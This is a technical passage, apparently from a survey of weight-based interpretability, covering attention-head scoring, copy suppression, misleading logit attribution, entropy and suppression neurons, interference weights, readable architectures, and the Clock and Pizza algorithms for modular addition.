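To compare these scores with activations, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's output through W_U. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names. The correlation was lowest for a word's last letter, at 0.36, and the location of a work, at 0.45. When they made the heads attend only to the word itself, the correlation for last letters rose to 0.67, so the surrounding text accounts for part of the mismatch. Both sets of scores use W_U, so their agreement shows that the heads produce similar outputs from real hidden states and raw embeddings, but not that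 the model depends on those outputs.

The interventions address that question. Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, up to 150 heads in Pythia 12B, and compared this with removing equally many random heads:

| Relation | All heads | Without top-scoring heads | Without random heads | Other relations, before → after removing top-scoring heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
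| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% → 92% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% → 74% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

So scores computed without running the model identified heads that matter for a particular task. The effect was very specific for capitals and names, but less specific for comparatives. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than the drops in both comparisons.

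MAPS also recovered all the heads for copying names and finding capitals that earlier work had identified in GPT-2 small and medium, along with 25 and 46 others that seemed to do similar things. Nobody has shown that the additional heads matter on the same tasks.

Describing a head without a relation in mind is less reliable. The largest entries in an OV table tend to involve tokens with long vectors, so Elhelo and Geva selected the tokens whose vectors W_OV lengthens most. In GPT-2 XL, the average overlap between the two selections was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dar and colleagues had used the largest entries, so their examples may give a poor picture of what a head mostly does. With the new selection, GPT-4o found a pattern in 60–96% of the heads in each middle and upper layer, but only 20–60% in the earliest and last layers. In 80% of cases, people agreed with GPT-4o about whether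 there was a pattern, which makes the descriptions plausible but doesn't test them against behavior.

MAPS doesn't use the QK circuit, so it can predict what a head will promote if it attends to "France", but not when the head will attend to "France".

### The head that suppresses copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete account of a single head, covering both circuits. It studies head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (the eighth head in the eleventh layer, since numbering starts at 0). Earlier research had found that this head lowers the probability of the correct answer on certain tasks, which seemed an odd thing for training to produce.

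"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" argues that head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small corrects naive copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

Raw rows of W_E are a poor way to test this. In GPT-2, a token's row in W_E is also its output vector, so a table built from raw rows can't distinguish a position that holds "love" from one that predicts it. McDougall and colleagues therefore represented each token in the text by an effective embedding, which was the output of the first feed-forward block, FF(norm(e_i)), without e_i added. Subtracting e_i from the stream after that block only changed the model's loss from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers appear not to depend on the raw row.

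If F is the table of effective embeddings, the OV table is F W_OV W_U. If the head performs copy suppression, the diagonal of this table should be strongly negative. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Many exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78.2% for cases where the head attended substantially to a token.

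The QK table, W_Uᵀ W_QK Fᵀ, uses output vectors for the queries because the head should respond to what the model is predicting. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest score in the token's row was for the token itself. The match was much weaker when effective embeddings replaced the output vectors, so the head doesn't simply attend to repeats of the current token. The same table, computed for every head in a second model, GPT-2 medium, singled out two heads. Both were among the three that most strongly opposed the correct answer on a standard test, so the table predicted the heads' behavior from their weights.

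McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from head 10.7 except copy suppression. From each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowered that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with average values. This changed the model's output probabilities 76.9% less than replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average did. They describe this as explaining 76.9% of the head's effect.

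That share is 82% when measured by the average change in loss, but 45% if increases and decreases in loss can't cancel. Many other heads also scored above 50% under the same procedure, although none scored as high as head 10.7.

The weights also predicted the head's effect more accurately than they predicted when it would act. The 76.9% test used the model's actual intermediate predictions to select tokens. When McDougall and colleagues instead recomputed the attention using only the part of each state along the relevant output vector, they recovered 25% of the effect. Grouping related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token raised this to 61%. The head is also affected by a part of the state perpendicular to the output vectors, which they could not identify.

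### When contributions cancel

Head 10.7 was a favorable case because most of its effect on the loss comes from what it adds directly to the logits. Researchers often measure this direct effect with direct logit attribution, which uses vocabulary projection to calculate how much each component adds to a token's logit. But that amount can be very different from how much the logit would change if the component were removed.

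*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes later heads erasing an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with separate input and output tables. Head 0.2, in the first layer, writes a vector that stays in the residual stream until the third layer. There, six of the eight heads together remove about 90% of it by writing roughly its negative. When the researchers hid the output of head 0.2 from these heads, 91% of the vector remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally.

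Suppose the early head's vector raises a token's logit by 2, and later heads remove 90% of that increase. Direct logit attribution assigns +2 to the early head and −1.8 to the later ones. If the later heads respond in proportion to the early head's output, removing the early head also removes most of their response, and the logit falls by only 0.2. Both attributions are algebraically correct, but neither measures an effect on the prediction. In GELU-4L, the attributions of head 0.2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70.

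Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts whose correct continuations aligned with head 0.2's vector. One prompt ended "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom" over "top". Direct logit attribution gave head 0.2 substantial credit. But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its credit stayed the same, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose "bottom". The same replacement greatly changed the credit given to four other high-credit heads.

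This was one head in one small model, but large opposing contributions are common. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) calculated the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions that lowered the predicted token's logit added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. A prediction seemed to depend on thousands of components when contributions were measured against their sum regardless of sign, but on dozens when they were measured against the net. In the paper's main model, keeping eight components at the final position was enough to produce the same token. Cancellation on this scale need not come from erasure, but it makes a component's individual contribution a poor measure of its importance.

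### Skipped layers, normalization and composition

A head's tables can mislead because they leave out the layers before and after it. Rows of W_E are the correct inputs only in the first layer, where *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* used an exact breakdown of GPT-2's attention to explain why it prefers nearby tokens and how it joins word fragments. Effective embeddings help in later layers, but they still omit everything computed between them and the head. Restricting head 10.7's keys to effective embeddings lowered its attention to important tokens by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. On the output side, multiplying by W_U assumes that later layers pass on what the head wrote unchanged. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies this assumption of a shared basis as the main limitation of vocabulary projection. This limitation probably explains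 why MAPS finds fewer patterns in early layers.

Leaving out normalization causes a different error, which affects the QK table more than the OV table. Dar and colleagues left it out on the grounds that it changes only a vector's length. This doesn't affect the ranking of tokens within a row of the OV table, because normalization scales every entry in the row by the same factor. But it can change the ranking of source tokens by attention score, because normalization scales each source vector by a factor that depends on its length. For example, with a query of (1, 0), source vectors of (4, 4) and (2, 0), and W_QK equal to the identity, the raw scores are 4 and 2. RMSNorm turns the source vectors into (1, 1) and about (1.41, 0), so the second now has the higher score. Normalizing the rows before computing the table, as McDougall and colleagues did, prevents this error.

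Even with the right inputs and scaling, reading one head in isolation can lead to errors, because its effect depends on other heads. An induction head needs the output of a previous-token head, and an erasing head removes an earlier head's contribution. Several heads can also share one function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that most heads in one layer of the model it examined helped attend to the previous token, and it found weak evidence that they read different parts of the state. A table for any one of these heads would show only part of the mechanism.

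### Reading heads without tokens

Some recent studies describe a head by the directions it amplifies most, and only then look for tokens. They use singular value decomposition, which splits the OV product into separate channels:

W_OV = Σ_k σ_k a_kᵀ b_k

The head writes direction b_k in proportion to how much of direction a_k is in the state, scaled by σ_k. The same decomposition of W_QK gives pairs of directions that produce a high attention score when one is present at the current position and the other at the source. *Beyond Components* (2025) also appends a constant 1 to the state to include the bias terms, which MAPS and Dar et al. left out. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), a head passes information when two tokens match a strong pair of QK directions and the source token also matches a strong input direction of the OV product.

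These directions may not correspond to anything meaningful, because the decomposition always produces directions at right angles to one another, even if the model's features are not. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that the directions came to align with the features during training in a toy model, where the researchers knew the features in advance. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares heads by the whole set of directions each one uses, and names each set by the output vectors that fit best within it.

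Removing both token tables hides which tokens a head works on, but the relations between heads remain visible in the weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained three small models to predict text one character at a time, on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English. Claude Opus 5.5 received only the four middle layers, and could do calculations on the weights but not run the model. In all 15 attempts, its list of copying heads included the one Kundu had identified by running the full model on repeated random characters. It often listed others too, but every head it listed had a higher measured score than every head it left out.

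Claude also answered "English" all 15 times when asked what language the model had learned, so it was right only for the English model. It missed the strongest previous-token head in the Python model because it assumed such heads occur only in the first layer. Kundu reports that in an earlier study of similar models by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified both the copying heads and the language in every attempt. Claude's failure therefore doesn't show that the middle layers contain no information about the language.

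## Feed-forward neurons read from their weights

A feed-forward block is harder to turn into a table of tokens than an attention head, because a nonlinear function sits between the weights that read from the residual stream and the weights that write to it. The writing half is still linear. A neuron with activation m and output vector v adds mv to the stream. If later layers leave this contribution alone and the scale of the final normalization stays the same, the logit of token t changes by

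m (v·u_t)

where u_t is the token's column of W_U. The vocabulary projection vW_U holds the score v·u_t for every token, so it lists the tokens that the neuron promotes directly. The scores are the same for every text, and only the activation varies. If "tea" scores 0.5 and "shoes" scores −0.5, an activation of 2 multiplies the odds of "tea" relative to "shoes" by e², or about 7.4. A negative activation reverses the list.

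### How often the lists make sense

Dar and colleagues picked out readable examples of such projections by hand. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, measured how common they are. They drew ten output vectors at random from each layer of two models, GPT-2 small and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, which gave 120 and 160 vectors. Graduate students looked at each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens and marked every pattern that at least four of the tokens shared, such as drinks or past-tense verbs. They did the same for random vectors with matching mean and standard deviation, and for the summed output of whole feed-forward blocks:

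| Projected vectors | Top tokens that fit a pattern, GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 37% | 55% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 23% |
| Outputs of whole blocks, not counting function words and punctuation | 12% | 20% |

The table's percentages are shares of tokens, so they don't mean that 37% of GPT-2's neurons have a nameable concept. A neuron with four drinks among its 30 tokens counts as 13% in the average. The results for random vectors show that people who search 30 tokens for a pattern will often find one. Geva and colleagues think that their figures are too low, since a pattern such as European villages near rivers is easy to miss. The low figures for whole blocks are a problem for the method, because each block adds its whole output to the stream.

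Geva and colleagues then used the lists to pick ten neurons in a larger GPT-2 whose top tokens included words like "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes. They held these neurons' activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. It fell only to 52.7% when they used ten neurons drawn at random from those whose top tokens a toxicity classifier had rated harmless. The lists could therefore be used to predict which neurons would push the text in the intended direction. The intervention also raised perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. Because it held the activations at 3 on every token, it shows what effect the neurons can have but not what they normally do.

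In a second application, Geva and colleagues predicted when the Wikipedia model's answer would no longer change by looking at which neurons contributed most. This let them skip 20% of the layers with 94% accuracy. The result is weaker evidence about the lists, because their rule grouped neurons by the similarity of their output vectors and didn't use the tokens.

### Singular vectors and the choice of baseline

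Many neurons have lists that mix unrelated topics, which suggests that single neurons may be the wrong unit to read. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Beren Millidge and Sid Black with noticing in 2022 that the singular vectors of a model's weights are often readable. Millidge and Black split W_out into channels, as with W_OV. Each channel pairs a pattern of neuron activations, a_k, with the direction it writes, b_k, at a strength σ_k. They projected each b_k onto the vocabulary, then did the same for W_in, using the side of each channel that has the width of the stream. Because GPT-2's tables are tied, the W_in projection also lists the tokens whose raw embeddings excite the channel most.

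GPT-3 labelled the first 30 directions of every feed-forward matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. It found a common theme in 70–80% of them, more often in later layers than in early ones. But it also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and a second prompt caught only some of these. When Millidge and Black labelled directions in GPT-2 medium themselves, they found those with smaller singular values less readable, but GPT-3's labels showed no such decline. They saw no themes in random Gaussian matrices.

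However, a Gaussian matrix is a weak baseline because it has no relation to the model's training text. Latent semantic analysis applies the same decomposition to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, and it yields readable directions without a language model. Readable singular vectors may therefore show only that the weights reflect which words occur together.

Even a small overlap with one token's vector can make a list readable. Among 50,257 independent random vectors of width 768, the best match for a given vector has a cosine of about 0.15. If a neuron's output vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the vector for "dog", "dog" will probably come first, with "dogs" and "puppy" close behind because their vectors are similar. But this component makes up only 9% of the output vector's squared length, and the list doesn't describe the other 91%. A better baseline would be random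 vectors that overlap with the output table as much as real neurons' output vectors do. If their lists were equally readable, the themes would reflect the table's geometry and not anything particular to the neuron.

*Small Singular Values Matter* also uses a random baseline, but it compares a matrix's singular values with those that random matrix theory predicts for pure noise. The largest values departed from the prediction, as expected, but so did the smallest, which analysts usually discard. The corresponding directions also overlapped with those in which the model's activations vary. This comparison can show where training changed the matrix without anyone having to judge a word list, but it doesn't show what those changes do.

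Two further problems are specific to the decomposition. First, when two singular values are nearly equal, the directions of their singular vectors are barely determined. If b₁ is about fire and b₂ about law, and σ₁ = σ₂, then (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₁ − b₂)/√2 are equally valid singular vectors, and both of their lists mix the two topics. Second, in a feed-forward block, the pattern a_k may never occur, because the nonlinear function restricts which activations can appear together. Interventions would help here, but Millidge and Black tested an attention head rather than a feed-forward block. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the head's "fire" direction lowered the word's probability more than deleting other directions did, but a single deletion rarely changed what the model wrote. More recent work, including *Beyond Components* and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for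 Transformers*, still treats singular directions as units of computation, and the second paper proposes them as a less compute-intensive alternative to training a separate network to find features.

### Neurons that suppress what is about to come

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) classified neurons by the distribution of similarities between each neuron's output vector and every column of W_U, rather than by judging lists by eye. A few strongly positive values indicate a prediction neuron, which promotes a small set of tokens such as the years from 1700 to 2050. A few strongly negative values indicate a suppression neuron. In five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became common after the middle layers, and suppression neurons predominated at the very end of the network. Pythia models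 with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters had much the same pattern, so the pattern isn't a result of GPT-2's tied tables.

This qualifies a conclusion that Geva and colleagues drew from the projections. They found that when a new token becomes the top candidate, a few neurons push it up strongly, while the token it replaces is barely pushed down. They inferred that feed-forward blocks work mainly by promoting tokens, although they also saw strong negative scores in the last layers.

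The output vector of a suppression neuron correctly gives its direct effect, but the neuron's role depends on when it fires, and its token list can be misleading about that. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the suppressed set. A neuron that lowers the logits of years, for example, fires more often when the next token is a year, although its list might suggest that it fires where a year is out of place. They suggest that several prediction and suppression neurons together estimate how likely a year is, with the suppression neurons correcting an estimate that is too high.

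### Neurons with an almost empty list

Some neurons have long output vectors that hardly change the logits. If these vectors did nothing, weight decay should have shrunk them during training. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a last-layer neuron with the 15th-longest weights in the model. Its effect on the logits was the most uniform of any neuron, and the softmax cancels a uniform effect.

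A small example shows how such a neuron can still change the output. Give the three-token model from the beginning a third coordinate that W_U does not use, so the columns are (−1, 0, 0) for "new", (1, −1, 0) for "York" and (1, 1, 0) for "shoes". Let the final state be (1, −1, 1), whose root mean square is 1. A neuron with output vector (0, 0, 1) has a vocabulary projection of (0, 0, 0). With an activation of 4, it changes the state to (1, −1, 5), whose root mean square is 3, and RMSNorm then divides every coordinate by 3:

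| State | Divisor | Logit of "new" | Logit of "York" | Logit of "shoes" | Probability of "York" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron, (1, −1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| With the neuron, (1, −1, 5) | 3 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 53% |
| With the neuron, divisor held at 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 84% |

The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. The neuron raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.63 nats if "York" is correct and lowers it from 3.17 to 1.63 nats if "new" is correct. A neuron of this kind can therefore reduce the loss when the model is confidently wrong. An activation of −1 instead cancels the third coordinate, which lowers the divisor and raises the probability of "York" to 90%.

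*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that real models have such unused directions. The 768 singular values of GPT-2 small's output table drop almost to zero after about the 755th. The last dozen or so directions therefore form an approximate null space, so adding a vector within it leaves the logits nearly unchanged. The suspected neurons, known as entropy neurons, wrote almost entirely into this space.

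The weights were enough to flag these neurons but not to explain what they do. According to Stolfo and colleagues, Katz and Belinkov had noticed the same kind of neuron earlier and speculated that it adds a constant bias. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that it controls confidence, and tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at different values. Larger values increased the final normalization's divisor and flattened the distribution, but hardly changed the correct token's rank. They pointed out that forcing an activation doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way. In some cases, a higher activation made the distribution sharper instead.

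Stolfo and colleagues separated the two routes by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in loss, first with the divisor free to change and then with it held fixed, as in the last row of the table above. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the divisor fixed. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect must have another source.

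GPT-2 small uses one of these entropy neurons when it reads the same 100 tokens twice. Its induction heads make it very confident during the repeat, and the neuron limits that confidence. Keeping the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during the repeat reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by up to 70%. Forcing three induction heads to attend only to the first token brought the neuron's activation most of the way back to its level before the repeat. These heads therefore cause most of the rise in the neuron's activation, which neither its projection nor its length reveals.

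For another group, which Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, the list of promoted and suppressed tokens is informative but misleading about their effect on predictions. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Interventions showed that one in Pythia-410M moves predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, even though it promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This happens because the model, on average, overpredicts common tokens.

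### Directions that attention still uses

A vector that W_U maps almost to zero can still affect attention heads in later layers, which read the stream through W_Q, W_K and W_V. Stolfo and colleagues connect their null space to Cancedda (2024), who associated the same weak directions of W_U with attention sinks. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, to which many heads give most of their attention.

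Gurnee and colleagues describe how a neuron can suppress an attention head's output by increasing the head's attention to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the vector copied from the first token is 19 times shorter than the vector copied from an average token. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends mostly to the first token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If k is the first token's key, the product v W_Q kᵀ estimates whether a neuron with output vector v will raise attention to that token. For a layer 4 neuron that scored highly for one head in layer 5, deleting the neuron's contribution to the head's input lowered the head's attention to the first token and increased the head's output. The calculation doesn't use W_U, so the neuron's token list would be irrelevant to this effect even if it were readable.

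### Connections that nobody needs

Even a correct list contains entries that serve no purpose. In GPT-2 small, the table W_out W_U for one layer has 3,072 rows and 50,257 columns, or 154 million entries. The two matrices that produce it have only 41 million numbers in total, so training can't set each entry separately. Suppose we add a fourth token, with column (1, 0), to the two-dimensional example with three tokens. A neuron that writes (1, −1) to promote "York" raises the logit for "York" by 2 and the fourth token's logit by 1, whether or not the fourth token ever occurs where "York" does.

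Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such entries interference weights. They trained a small network to pass 100 features, each rarely active, through 20 dimensions and recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but the trained table also contained many connections between different features. The useful weights were large and positive in both of two training runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

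In a second toy model with a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so an analyst could not cleanly separate them with a size cutoff. Olah and colleagues call their results preliminary and have low confidence in them. They also suggest that interference weights might help explain adversarial inputs, which people design to make a model fail. A connection that never matters on ordinary text could matter on these inputs.

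Interference also occurs in a trained language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. In W_E W_U, the highest entry in the row for "IN" belongs to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. In "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", although no single part of the model ranks "E" first. The direct path, which here also includes a vector for the token's position, gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the feed-forward block to "ATION". "E" gets the highest total because all three give it a fairly high score.

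Turner and colleagues then expanded the model into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. They obtained the features by training a separate network to imitate the feed-forward block. They estimated how much each connection changes the output, and for a sample of connections they also measured whether removal raises or lowers the loss. For "IN", sorting by estimated effect on the output moved "utions" far down and put "T" and "E" at the top. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest raw weights were already useful. The size of a weight is therefore only sometimes a good guide to a connection's importance. Telling when it is took hundreds of millions of tokens of text, so the evidence no longer comes from the weights alone.

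Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But nearly half of the sampled connections seemed to help at least slightly, and keeping only those with a statistically clear benefit would still leave tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that units other than tokens and features would give a shorter description.

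### Models designed to be readable

Since the nonlinear function is what keeps a feed-forward block from becoming a table, one remedy is to remove it. A bilinear layer computes

[(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_up)] W_down

which is SwiGLU without the SiLU function. Write g_i and p_i for neuron i's columns of W_gate and W_up, and v_i for its output vector. The layer's direct contribution to the logit of token t is then

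Σ_i (v_i·u_t)(x g_i)(x p_i) = x B_t xᵀ, where B_t = Σ_i (v_i·u_t) g_i p_iᵀ

The matrix B_t comes from the weights alone and covers every possible input x. Only its symmetric part matters, and that part has eigenvectors q_k at right angles to each other, so the contribution equals Σ_k λ_k (x·q_k)². For example, if a layer multiplies two coordinates a and b, the result is

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

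The token's logit therefore rises when a and b have the same sign and falls when their signs differ. A layer of ordinary neurons cannot be decomposed exactly in this way, because its contribution to a logit is not a quadratic function of x.

Pearce and colleagues (2025) developed this approach. Oskin (2026) reports in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* that bilinear language models perform about as well as conventional ones. However, the method applies only to models with bilinear layers, which most current models lack. *Weight-based Decomposition*, which argues for such layers, acknowledges that the method's features are not necessarily sparse, so many can be active at once and an explanation of one prediction may be long. The directions q_k also refer to the state entering the layer, which in a deep network is no longer a token embedding, so researchers still have to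 work out what the directions mean.

Oskin instead restricts what each unit can detect. Two sigmoid functions produce values A and B between 0 and 1, and the units compute A·B, which means "A and B", and A·(1 − B), which means "A but not B". Extra terms in the loss push A and B towards 0 or 1. The first attempt failed because of an identity. For a value v with mean μ,

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance of v

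The left side is the penalty for outputs that fall between 0 and 1. It is zero for a detector that switches between the two values, but also for one that always outputs 0. In the first attempt, only 2% of the feed-forward detectors both gave outputs near 0 or 1 and responded to the input, and perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 153 to 240. Adding a penalty for low variance lowered perplexity to 144. After Oskin also let each unit learn how much to blend its logical operation with an ordinary nonlinear function, 78% of the detectors met both criteria, and overall quality was close to that of a conventional model. These results come from models with 125 million parameters, each trained once.

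Oskin left the output weights unrestricted. When these weights were projected through W_U, only 38.7% of the feed-forward units promoted tokens from a nameable category. Many units therefore respond to their input in a clear-cut way but produce an output that W_U does not map to such a category.

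## Modular addition: similar tables, different algorithms

Researchers can check their interpretation of a network's tables most thoroughly on a task small enough to test completely. A common choice is addition modulo p, in which the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, a clock adds hours modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The vocabulary is little more than the p numbers, and there are only p² input pairs, so researchers can run the network on all of them.

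### Why numbers end up on circles

Sums modulo p wrap around, and so do angles. A network can therefore represent the number a by the vector

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding b then amounts to rotating the vector by the angle wb. With k = 1, the numbers follow one another around the circle. With k = 5 on a 12-hour dial, 1 sits where 5 would normally be and 2 sits where 10 would be.

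Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, propose an explanation for why training produces such circles in both tables. If the output table's columns lie in a plane, the loss is lowest when they are equally spaced around a circle. The gradient that reaches the final state is always a combination of these columns, so it moves states only within that plane, while weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it. The input vectors then line up with the output circle. However, the argument assumes that the columns lie in a plane, and trained networks often use several circles at once. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the particular frequencies that emerge to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights happen to favor certain solutions.

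Transformers that learn modular addition often arrange their number embeddings in a circle, but not always. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied a strict test for circular embeddings to transformers that had learned the task. 34% of one-layer models passed, as did between 6% and 12% of models with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve.

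### From periodic embeddings to an algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network had separate input and output tables and no normalization, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer the rest. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

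The Fourier transform of W_E, which splits the table into waves, had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. This suggested that the network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. But W_E doesn't show how the layers combine the positions of two numbers, and only five of the six frequencies mattered much in later parts of the network.

The next step needed the weights of the feed-forward layer. The product W_out W_U, which gives each neuron's effect on each logit, consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The network therefore scores each possible answer c by means of cos(wc) and sin(wc). The weights had still not shown what the neurons feed into those ten directions, so Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every pair and projected the neurons' activations onto them. The results closely followed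 cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained 93–98% of the variance. Each frequency then contributes to the logit of c a multiple of

cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

This is largest when c is the correct answer. With one circle and k = 1, the correct answer would score only 0.0015 higher than an answer that is off by one, but using several circles makes the gap much larger. For an answer that is off by one, the cosines at this network's five frequencies are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. With equal weights, they add up to −1.97, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

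Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by intervening on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the part of the neurons' activations in the ten directions, the loss fell by half. Removing that part instead raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing.

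The algorithm was also slow to appear in the tables during training. The network built it gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but its weights became sharply concentrated on a few frequencies only after that, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues asked whether networks with circular tables must all use this algorithm, which they call the Clock. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had heads that gave every position the same weight, so those heads could only add the vectors for a and b.

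The Clock has to multiply. It starts from the vectors (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb) and forms

cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = cos(w(a+b))

sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb = sin(w(a+b))

The dot product of (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)) with the output vector (cos wc, sin wc) is cos(w(a+b−c)). Ordinary attention can help with the multiplication, because a head multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the tokens.

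The second algorithm, the Pizza, begins by averaging the two input vectors:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average points at half the angle of the sum, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. On a 12-hour dial, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 both give 4, but the average points towards 2 for the first pair and towards 8 for the second. All pairs with the same sum therefore have averages on one line through the center, and the regions around these lines form the slices that give the algorithm its name.

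The network still has to double the angle and remove the sign. Both follow from the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. If (x, y) is the average, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b))

|x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| sin(w(a+b))

Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dot product with (cos wc, sin wc) is then

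|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock formula multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues proved that a factor of cos(w(a−b)/2) appears whenever a network applies the same single-frequency function to a and b and adds the results, so the factor suggests that the network did this addition before any nonlinear step.

Both algorithms use the same circular input and output vectors, so the cosines, lengths and nearest neighbors within the two tables can't distinguish the algorithms. Zhong and colleagues also traced all the weights of a related attention-free network that used the Pizza algorithm. The circles in its two tables came in pairs with the same frequency, just as the Clock formula would require.

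### An opposite pair on a 12-hour dial

The two algorithms differ most when a and b lie opposite each other on the circle. With k = 1 on a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have the vectors (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), which average to (0, 0). The vectors for 2 and 8 also average to (0, 0), although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. The Pizza algorithm therefore gives every answer a logit of zero for both pairs. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of 1 and 7 to get (−0.5, −0.87), which is the position of 8.

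Here are four pairs that add up to 8:

| Pair | Length of average | Clock: logit of 8 | Clock: lead over 7 and 9 | Pizza: logit of 8 | Pizza: lead over 7 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1 and 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

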